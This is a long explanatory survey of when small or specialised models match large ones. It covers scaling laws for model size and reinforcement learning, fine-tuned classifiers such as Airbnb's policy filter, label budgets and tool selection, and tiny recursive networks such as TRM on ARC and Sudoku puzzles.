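Larger models can store more facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used controlled sets of facts, such as the capitals of countries, to measure how much a model can store. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter, where one bit records the answer to a yes-or-no question. A 7-billion-parameter model could therefore hold about 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Another study put the limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual recall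 to estimate the size of models whose developers don't publish it.

At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 2 gigabytes of facts and a 671-billion-parameter model about 168. Fine-tuning can change which facts a model stores, but it can't increase the model's capacity.

Few models are likely to store as many facts as their size allows, because a fact must appear many times in training before a model stores it reliably. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Specialised training helps by repeating the facts that matter for one field.

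Larger models also learn more from each example. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a larger model needs fewer training tokens to reach a given loss. This advantage matters most when specialist data are scarce, which is also when developers would most like to substitute specialised training for size.

The model size a task needs depends largely on whether the task requires recalling facts or following a procedure. Malaquias Junior and colleagues couldn't use models below 1.5 billion parameters, because these did no better than chance on the Brazilian exams. A bar exam tests many separate rules, and a model that hasn't stored a rule can rarely work it out. In chess, by contrast, the board shows everything a player needs to know about the position. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*,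 trained models with as few as 20 million parameters to solve chess puzzles. Specialised training can therefore replace more size when the problem contains the information needed to solve it. For some factual tasks, a developer can supply that information by putting the relevant documents in the prompt.

### How reinforcement learning scales

With a verifier, a developer can keep generating training attempts, so specialist text is no longer the main limit. But performance may still level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how far reinforcement learning can take a model. Their results follow an S-shaped curve:

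R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share before training. A is the ceiling, the share the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For Khatri and colleagues' best recipe, B was about 2, which means a model reaches 90% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Further training then adds little unless something raises the ceiling. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

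The ceiling depends partly on the training recipe. In one experiment, computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, had a much higher ceiling than the 8B model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. That fraction excludes pretraining compute, and the two models differ in architecture as well as size.

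Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, offer a cleaner comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems and included model size in the formula:

log(loss) = −k(N) × log(C) + E(N)

k(N) = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

Here the loss is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, C is training compute and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the starting level for each model size. The learning efficiency k(N) measures how quickly errors fall as compute grows. It rises with model size but approaches a limit, K_max. A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum efficiency, and a model nine times that size has 90% of it.

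Larger models generally did better for the same compute, but the gain in efficiency tapered off above 32 billion parameters. With little compute available, the 32B model outperformed the 72B because each training step used less compute, so it could take more steps. Llama 3 models followed a similar curve but performed worse. The 70B Llama solved about 50% of the test problems and the 72B Qwen about 59%, so the base model also matters when two models are almost the same size.

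Specialist problems can also be scarce, but Tan and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set up to 25 times worked about as well as using new problems. At 100 repetitions, the models overfitted. The training barely raised scores in other subjects, such as programming and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

In the long run, the first formula levels off at a ceiling, while the second has no ceiling below a perfect score. This difference may matter less than it seems. Shen and colleagues point out that most of their own runs ended long before any plateau, in the range where an S-shaped curve looks almost straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that both kinds of curve can approximate the same process, in which training shifts a model towards some of the strategies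 it already has. In the paper's tests, fitted curves predicted later training more or less accurately depending on the training problems and the subject of the test. A ceiling fitted to a run that stopped early is therefore a rough guide at best.

Shen and colleagues went further by varying pretraining and reinforcement learning together. They first trained models on records of human chess games, then fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and finally used reinforcement learning on puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning they derived a joint law:

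score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

C is the compute for reinforcement learning, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term is the expected score after 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and it is higher for models with lower pretraining loss. In the second term, g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. It rises with the amount of pretraining and, more weakly, with model size.

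The best way to divide a budget therefore depends on its size. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% with a small budget to 32% with a large one. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. Shen and colleagues also tested part of the law in mathematics, using versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher after reinforcement learning and gained more from each tenfold increase in compute, although this test didn't vary model size. In the chess experiments the pretraining was itself specialised, so the law shows the value of a strong starting point, which need not be general.

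### Substitutes or complements?

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if more of one raises the return on the other. Both can be true at once, as in the formula from Hernandez and colleagues. A developer can reach a given amount of transferred data with a small model and a lot of Python or with a large model and less Python. But each additional character of Python adds 2.4 times as much transferred data in a model ten times larger. The joint law for chess has the same property, since a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds more points when the model is larger.

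This explains why small specialists can beat much larger general-purpose models even though size still helps. The small model wins most easily when the large one has had no special training. When both have had the same training, the large one usually leads, as it did at every amount of data Grangier and colleagues tested and when Lin and colleagues trained 8B and 32B provers. Most exceptions occur when compute is tightly limited. For example, Tan and colleagues' 32B model outperformed their 72B model at small compute budgets. The best model size tends to increase with the compute budget, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the same pattern for reinforcement learning outside language modelling.

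A developer may still prefer the small specialist because it is cheaper to run. Grangier and colleagues' large model needed about four times as much GPU time as the small one to process the same amount of text. A developer handling billions of requests may accept a slightly worse score to save that money, and can spend part of the savings on more specialist data.

Better training recipes could also change how much model size specialised training is worth. Most of these estimates come from training in separate stages, with general text first and the target task last. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, overlapped the stages when training a 124-million-parameter model on reasoning puzzles. They mixed worked solutions into the last part of pretraining and kept using them during reinforcement learning. For the same total compute, the model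 solved more puzzles than one trained in separate stages. They ran this experiment at only one size, so it doesn't show whether small models would gain more than large ones.

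## When does a fine-tuned small model match frontier models on routine language tasks?

On some routine jobs, a small model can lower a company's running costs without scoring worse. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha, November 2026) describes one such job at the rental platform Airbnb. It compares a small fine-tuned model with models that had no training on the task, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

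### Airbnb's policy classifier

The classifier checks whether content users want to publish breaks Airbnb's policy on pricing and payment transparency. It handles thousands of requests a minute. Content can't appear until the classifier has scored it, so Airbnb allows 200 milliseconds per request. Every false alarm blocks legitimate content.

Gibson and Elmalaha fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, an open-weight Google model with 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's own examples. They tested it on 10,000 examples held out of training and gave every model the same prompt of about 400 words.

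The quality measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the policy) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't score well by flagging everything. GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.82 × 0.96 ÷ (0.82 + 0.96) ≈ 0.88. It caught nearly all the violations, but 18 of every 100 items it flagged were legitimate.

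Fine-tuning raised Gemma4-E2B's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902, about the same as the best proprietary models. The fine-tuned model's median response time was 35 milliseconds, and 99% of its responses took no more than about 85 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a median of about 900 milliseconds even on their lowest reasoning setting, so neither could have met Airbnb's response-time limit.

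The evaluation slightly favoured the fine-tuned model. That model returns a score, and the operator chooses how high the score must be to flag an item. For every model of this kind, Gibson and Elmalaha tried a range of thresholds and reported the best F1. Most of the proprietary models return only true or false, so they had one fixed balance between precision and recall. GPT-6.1 Sol's balance leaned towards recall, and a stricter version of it might have had a higher F1. The fine-tuned model's two-point lead is therefore too small to show that it is better. The adjustable threshold is still useful to Airbnb, which wants few false alarms and could otherwise reduce them only by rewriting the prompt.

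Gibson and Elmalaha also tried a 2,700-word prompt that described each type of violation, with worked examples and common false alarms. The proprietary language models gained one to three points and roughly matched the fine-tuned model. The models fast enough for Airbnb gained little and stayed far behind. Detailed written rules could thus replace training examples for the large models but not the small ones.

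The cost comparison depends on volume, because a rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while the cost of using a proprietary model rises with every request. The two frontier models were cheaper than a dedicated GPU below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute (30 a minute is about 43,000 a day). At 3,000 requests a minute, the frontier models would cost 100 to 200 times as much as the GPU, based on the same break-even points. These figures cover GPU rental and list prices for tokens, but not the cost of labelling examples or training and maintaining the model.

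### How many labels it takes

Few organisations have hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, meaning examples with the correct answer attached, but a common estimate in 2024 was that far fewer were needed. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) found in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* that specialised models needed about 100 on average to match general-purpose ones. Their small models included BERT and RoBERTa, which are encoders that read a whole passage at once and output a category instead of text. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B.

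The number of labels needed varied widely by task. The encoders needed about 30 labels to beat general-purpose models that had no examples in their prompts at sorting questions into six types, but 4,250 to beat them at answering yes-or-no questions. When the prompts included examples, the numbers rose to 250 and 5,000. Because results also varied between training runs, the encoders needed two to three times as many labels to win reliably as they did to win on average.

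General-purpose models have improved since. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured break-even points against Jev, a commercial decision model released in September 2026. Jev returns a probability for each answer the user allows, without writing text, and needs no training on the task. Iqbal and colleagues counted a small model as ahead only when the 95% interval for its lead lay above zero.

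| Task | Classes | Labels needed, encoder (DeBERTa-v3-large) | Labels needed, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100–250 | at most 100 |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | at most 100 |
| Question types | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| User requests (HWU64) | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| User requests (CLINC150) | 150 | not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500, by a narrow margin |

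On the question-type dataset, which both studies used, an encoder needed about 30 labels in the 2024 study for its average score to pass the general-purpose model's, and about 765 in the 2026 study, even though the newer encoder was larger. The training schedules also differed, so better general-purpose models may not explain the whole increase.

A more capable base model reduces the number of labels needed. Iqbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With 100 labels on CLINC150, 50 of the 150 classes had no training example. The encoder scored 76 points below Jev, while Qwen3.5-4B scored only 2.6 points below, probably because it could already interpret the class names. For both sets of user requests, each test question offered only about 20 of the possible classes, so these results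 don't show how well the models choose among all 64 or 150.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, examined what a model learns from labels that it doesn't get from a prompt. For each of 24 published papers, they replaced the paper's own model with Jev, using only a prompt. Jev matched or beat all eight methods that hadn't learned from the paper's labels, but only 4 of the 38 that had. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, also found that the ranking of models depends on whether labels exist.

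Jev fell short on 34 test sets. Šuppa and Kopčan traced 18 of these shortfalls mainly to annotators' conventions that the label names don't reveal. In one collection of hate speech, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Conventions probably explain only part of the shortfall, because adding them to the prompt raised scores by 2.5 points, while a full automated search for better questions raised them by 14.4.

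Šuppa and Kopčan then used 500 training labels, and several hundred more for validation, on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B closed a median of 97% of the gap to the published methods, and fine-tuning an encoder closed 59%. The automated search closed 72% without training any model, at a median cost of $1.66. A developer with a few hundred labels can therefore use the search as a cheap alternative to fine-tuning, unless they need the last few points of performance.

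### Choosing tools for an agent

Some routine tasks involve several decisions. An agent may have to choose from thousands of tools, such as functions for booking a flight or finding a hotel, and their descriptions don't all fit in one prompt. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained small models for this job (*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, October 2026). The model splits a user's request into parts, a keyword search finds up to 15 candidate tools for each part, and the model picks one tool per part.

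Meta's 402-billion-parameter Llama-4-Maverick generated the first training examples. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on these examples, then trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using separate rewards for planning and tool selection. The planning reward was an F1 score. Precision was the share of the plan's parts that led the search to a needed tool, and recall was the share of needed tools found, with less credit for tools that appeared low in the search results. The selection reward was 1 for the right tool and 0 otherwise.

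The test had 2,124 requests, and a model succeeded on a request only if it chose exactly the right set of tools. The trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters succeeded on 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5% of requests. Maverick succeeded on 30.6% with the best of four prompting methods and on 10.1% with the procedure designed for the small models. The untrained 8B model succeeded on 20.5%.

By October 2026, Maverick was well behind the frontier. Meta had released it 18 months earlier, in April 2025, and Airbnb was now comparing the prices of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhou and colleagues note that existing systems use models such as Claude or ChatGPT to select tools, but they tested neither. Their study shows that small models can outperform their own teacher at this task, but not whether they can match frontier models. The small models were also trained on up to 21,361 requests with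 the same kind of answer key as the test, while Maverick had only a few examples in its prompt to show which tools the key would count as necessary.

The trained models kept some of their advantage with unfamiliar tools. On Gorilla, where every request needs a single tool, the 8B model succeeded on 29.9% of requests and Maverick on at most 16%. On TaskBench, which has unfamiliar subjects and needs several tools per request, Maverick did better, 80.6% to 72.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge of the subject needed to split up a request.

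### The case for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, published in June 2025, generalises from results like these and gives seven reasons for letting small models do most of the work in agents:

1. Small models are already capable enough. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, matched 30-billion-parameter models at commonsense reasoning and programming while running about 15 times faster.
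2. They cost less to run. Serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.
3. They are easier to change, since fine-tuning takes only a few GPU-hours.
4. An agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do.
5. The software around the model expects output in one strict format. A small model trained on that format alone should make fewer formatting mistakes.
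6. An agent can use several models, so developers can keep a large one for the steps that need it.
7. Agents generate their own training data. Developers can record the large model's requests and answers, and 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough to fine-tune a small replacement.

Sometimes far fewer examples are enough. Licardo and Tanković (2025), in *Performance Trade-offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce*, had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 shopping-cart requests, such as one to remove 12 lip balms. Fine-tuning on them raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 82% to 99%, while GPT-4.1 scored 100%. But the test had only 100 requests, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 96% without fine-tuning, so the task was too easy to show much about the limits of small models.

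The paper's own strongest counter-argument is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation. This argument is based on the scaling laws for model size and on a proposed "semantic hub", a mechanism that may let large models connect meanings across languages and subjects. Small models may lack the capacity to form one.

The paper replies that scaling-law studies usually keep the architecture fixed, although different designs may suit different sizes, and that they leave out fine-tuning for the task. It adds that a small model can do more reasoning or make more attempts for the same cost, and that agents break complex problems into steps so simple that the semantic hub would add little.

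The reply about fine-tuning has the best support, including Airbnb's result, but it doesn't fully answer the objection because only the small model received extra training. When Šuppa and Kopčan trained both kinds of model on the same 500 labels, the 27-billion-parameter model beat the best encoder on 9 of 13 tasks and lost on none.

A larger model isn't always more accurate after fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) fine-tuned a 149-million-parameter encoder and a 7-billion-parameter language model to sort patents into five classes. Both reached an F1 of about 0.85, but the encoder processed 93 documents a second, while the language model took about four seconds per document.

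The reply about simple steps is weaker, because a model or programmer must first divide the problem into those steps. Zhou and colleagues' small models seemed to struggle with this on TaskBench.

The paper also considers the objection that a large model can be cheaper to use. Its provider can pool requests from many customers and keep its GPUs busy, while a company running its own small models also has to pay for infrastructure and skilled staff. The paper concedes that this may be right in some cases. Airbnb's figures suggest that, for one task, the large provider is cheaper below 15 to 30 requests a minute, even before counting staff costs.

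### Conditions for a match

The successful cases have many labels, stable rules, high volume or tight limits on latency, and Airbnb's has all four. Many labels overall are not enough if some classes are rare. *Train After You Measure* (2026) describes an attempt to fine-tune a model on one user's emails. The study set a minimum of 15 training examples per class in advance, but the user had only 7 offers and 8 spam messages. The fine-tuned models did not beat a simple baseline by the planned three points. The shortage of examples may not be the only reason, since the test had just 135 emails and its margins of uncertainty were about 15 points wide.

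Stable rules matter because changing a fine-tuned model usually takes new labels and retraining, while a frontier model may need only a new prompt. Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a frontier model for tasks that change from week to week.

The inputs have to stay similar too. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) had models work out which of four mental-health forums a Reddit post came from. They then deleted the names of the conditions, such as "anxiety" and "depression", and tested most of the models again. These are the F1 scores for posts from the anxiety forum:

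| Model | Original posts | Names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| MentalBERT (110 million parameters), fine-tuned | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompt only | 0.806 | 0.720 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompt only | 0.846 | not tested |

On the original posts, both fine-tuned models scored higher than GPT-5.6 Luna but lower than Claude Sonnet 5. Without the condition names, both scored lower than GPT-5.6 Luna. About 69% of the anxiety posts contained "anxiety" or a related word, and the fine-tuned models had probably learned to rely on such words. A screening tool would be most useful for people who haven't yet named their condition, and their posts would look more like the posts without the names.

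At high volume, a fine-tuned small model saves enough to repay the cost of labelling and training. A tight latency limit can rule out frontier models regardless of their accuracy, as it did at Airbnb. Decision models are now another option for a company that needs speed but has few labels. One of them, Jev, was the most accurate of the untrained models that responded in under 100 milliseconds in Gibson and Elmalaha's tests.

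## How did networks with a few million parameters beat large language models at puzzles?

The small models that did well at routine language tasks were first trained on large amounts of general text, then specialised. In 2025, researchers trained far smaller networks on puzzles from scratch, and these networks beat several large language models. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), presented in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025). TRM, with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, while DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, scored 16%.

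### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test how well a system can learn something new. Each task has a few demonstrations, typically three, that pair an input grid with an output grid. One unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver gets a new input grid and two attempts to produce the right output. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

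A simple task might show green outlines on a black background. In each output grid, the cells inside closed outlines turn yellow, while outlines with a gap stay empty. The solver has to work out this rule and apply it to a grid with different outlines.

Every task has its own rule, so nobody can learn the rules in advance. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says the tasks require only concepts that children acquire early, such as objects and simple counting. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has more complex rules. At least two members of the public solved each of its tasks.

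Developers usually report scores on a public evaluation set. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark and an annual competition, checks some systems on hidden tasks, on which they often score lower.

### Reusing two layers

TRM consists of a single network with two layers, which it applies over and over. It works with three lists of numbers: the question x, the current answer y and a latent state z. The latent state holds intermediate work and doesn't correspond to any particular grid. TRM improves its answer in steps, each of which goes as follows:

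1. The network updates the latent state from all three lists, z ← f(x + y + z), six times in a row.
2. The same network updates the answer once, y ← f(y + z). Leaving out x distinguishes this job from the previous one.
3. The network goes through this cycle of seven passes three times.

During training, the program then compares y with the correct answer and adjusts the parameters. The next improvement step starts from the latest y and z, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has reached. Training allows up to 16 such steps per puzzle, but the program moves on sooner if a separate output estimates a high enough probability that the current answer is correct.

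The repetition makes a shallow network behave like a very deep one:

layers per improvement step = 3 cycles × 7 passes × 2 layers = 42

layers over 16 steps = 16 × 42 = 672

If each of the 672 layers had its own parameters, the network would need 336 times as many, or about 2.4 billion. TRM avoids storing them, but it still does the arithmetic for all 672 layers. For a grid of 900 cells, that takes about 4 × 10¹² FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per cell on each pass. On ARC, TRM also solves 1,000 recoloured, rotated, reflected or shifted versions of each puzzle and chooses the most common answer. This brings the total to about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, enough for DeepSeek R1, with 37 billion active parameters, to write about 57,000 tokens. TRM therefore replaces parameters partly with inference compute.

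### What the tiny network beat

Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested TRM on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, and Maze-Hard, which asks for the shortest path through a large maze. Each has only 1,000 training puzzles, though the training program adds altered copies. These are the percentages solved:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
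| TRM with attention | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 | 74.7 | 85.3 |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (ARC) | 29.6 | 2.4 | 87.4 | 0.0 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| Network without repetition | 27 million | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 37.0 | 4.9 | – | – |
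| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 | – | – |

Attention lets each cell draw on the others according to their content. Replacing it with fixed connections between positions worked well on the small Sudoku board but failed on mazes. TRM's best Sudoku and ARC scores therefore come from different versions of the model.

TRM did not beat every language model at the time, as Grok 4 scored well above it on both ARC benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had already scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task.

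The Sudoku result is the clearest case of a small network learning a general skill. All Sudokus have the same rules, and TRM solved 87% of about 423,000 new ones without further training. Ordinary software can also solve Sudokus, so the achievement is that TRM learned to solve them from 1,000 examples.

Repetition was essential to the network's accuracy. When Jolicoeur-Martineau reduced it so that each improvement step was 7 layers deep instead of 42, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 63.2%. Increasing the depth to 72 layers also lowered accuracy, to 84.2%. Giving the network four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions to keep the depth similar, lowered it to 79.5%. Larger models usually do better with the same specialised training, but a larger network can more easily memorise a set of only 1,000 distinct puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that such overfitting explains the result, but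 has no theory to support this.

### What drove the earlier model's score

TRM is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient released in June 2025. HRM has two networks, one for slow planning and one for fast, detailed work. Sapient's researchers compared this hierarchy to how the brain works and presented it as the main reason for the model's 41% score on ARC-AGI-1.

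That August, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The nine-point drop from its score on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks was larger than usual, but a model that had only overfitted to those tasks could have fallen to 10% or less.

The analysts then changed one part of the system at a time. They replaced the two networks with a same-sized plain transformer, the standard design for language models. Without any tuning, it came within about 5 points of HRM, so the hierarchy contributed little. HRM also used more compute, which may explain part of the gap.

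The number of improvement steps mattered much more. Adding a second step, which let the model revise its answer once, raised the score by 13 points, and going from one step to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A model trained with up to 16 steps but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found a similar pattern in a published copy of TRM, which scored 38.3% after its first recursion step and 40.5% by the fourth. Training both models to correct their answers seems to have improved their first answers.

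### Training on the puzzles to be solved

The most important finding was that training on other puzzles accounted for only about a quarter of HRM's score. Sapient had trained the model on 960 tasks: 400 ARC training tasks, 160 from a similar collection, and the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize trained it only on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% before.

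A language model receives a task's demonstrations in its prompt, together with the test grid. HRM and TRM instead receive only one input grid and an identifier for the puzzle, which they look up in a table of trained numbers. Through training on the demonstrations, the network learns which transformation belongs to each identifier, so at test time it can use the identifier to select the transformation to apply.

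Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identifiers in TRM with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero because the model had no information about which rule to use. It had not memorised the test answers, which were never in its training data. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each table entry may work like a key to a small program, which the shared network then runs, but they didn't look inside the network to check.

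TRM's reported size of 7 million parameters also leaves out the table. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's set-up, each altered version of each puzzle has its own entry of 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles and about 1,000 versions of each, the table holds up to 490 million numbers. Counting them would make TRM about 1,300 times smaller than DeepSeek R1, rather than 96,000 times. But each entry serves only one version of one puzzle, so the table isn't comparable to a language model's general knowledge.

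Voting also raises the score. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM only the original version of each puzzle, it scored 29.25%. Voting over 1,000 versions increased it to 40%.

This is test-time training, and it is a legitimate way to solve ARC because the demonstrations are there for the solver to learn from and the test outputs remain hidden. To check HRM, ARC Prize ran the whole procedure, including training, on the demonstrations of 100 hidden tasks. The run took just over nine hours and cost $1.48 per task.

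HRM and TRM train on all the evaluation tasks together, so what they learn from one task can help with another. A person solving the puzzles one by one wouldn't have this advantage. A stricter test would train a new network for each task. ARC Prize didn't run this test, but its analysts guessed that HRM would score about 21%.

The comparison with language models is less fair because DeepSeek R1 can answer a new puzzle without further training, while TRM has to be trained on the puzzle first. Jolicoeur-Martineau's ARC training took about three days on four H100 data-centre GPUs. The 45% is therefore the score of a training procedure that produces puzzle-specific solvers. It doesn't show that 7 million parameters are enough to solve an unfamiliar puzzle without training on it.

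Test-time training can also work on ARC without TRM's repeated improvement steps. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small plain transformer trained from scratch on the ARC training tasks and the evaluation demonstrations. Like TRM, it learns a separate entry for each puzzle. After an hour and a half of training on one consumer GPU, it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as TRM.

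### Three other approaches from 2025

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC relies least on prior training. It trains a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters on a single puzzle, then starts again from random weights for the next one. Training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. A rule that accounts for every demonstration takes less space than a list of all the coloured cells, so a short description is likely to contain the rule. According to ARC Prize (2025), CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer GPU. It scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

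SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, uses a pretrained language model to write programs that might turn the input grids into the output grids, then to revise the promising ones. Developers can test the programs by running them on the demonstrations. SOAR also fine-tunes the model on its own search attempts, much as in expert iteration. It reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1, more than TRM, but with a much larger network with general pretraining.

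NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks. It combined a model trained further at test time with components based on TRM, and its developers generated large numbers of artificial puzzles for training. These are its score and cost beside those of other systems ARC Prize and its HRM analysis reported that year:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2% | $1.68 |
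| NVARC | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% | $31 |

By December 2025, general-purpose models were more accurate than NVARC, the best competition entry, but NVARC cost about a quarter as much per task as Gemini 3 Pro and an eleventh as much as Claude Opus 4.5. Models with few parameters are not always cheaper, though. HRM had by far the lowest score, yet it cost more than Gemini 3 Pro because its bill included training.

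### Successors in 2026

Later versions of TRM improved most on puzzles with fixed rules. Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, noticed that TRM often gets stuck on a wrong answer. They added random noise to the latent state, ran up to 100 attempts in parallel, and chose among the answers using TRM's own estimate of whether each was correct. In one example, 92 of the 100 attempts remained stuck and 8 found the solution.

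This raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.3% to 98.75% without any retraining. On 49 pencil puzzles of five types, including Sudoku, it raised accuracy from 62.6% to 91.2%. Using about the same compute for one much longer attempt hardly helped. The best single language model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 34.7% of the pencil puzzles when it answered directly. Seven language models together solved 55.1%, where a puzzle counted as solved if any of them succeeded on any attempt.

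Sghaier and colleagues estimate that their model cost a tenth of a cent per puzzle, compared with $2.91 for Claude Opus 4.6. Their model's figure excludes the cost of training it on about 99,000 examples of the same kinds of puzzle. Nobody outside the companies that built the language models knows how many such puzzles those models were trained on. Newer models have since replaced all seven language models in the comparison. As with Airbnb's classifier, the rules were stable and training examples were plentiful.

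On ARC-AGI-2, the noise raised accuracy with one answer only from 7.4% to 8.5%, and accuracy with the usual two answers stayed at 9.7%. The model was much worse at recognising a correct ARC answer than a correct Sudoku solution, so extra attempts helped little.

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merged TRM's answer and latent state into a single state. Some numbers in this state change quickly and others slowly, and the model reads its answer only from the slow ones. With the same number of parameters as TRM, it reached 92.1% on Sudoku-Extreme, 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper also corrected an error in TRM's maze training. Some mazes have several equally short paths, and the test used a rule to choose one as the answer. Rotating a maze for training could produce an answer that broke this rule. With consistent answers, the original TRM solved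 94.5% of mazes instead of 85.3%.

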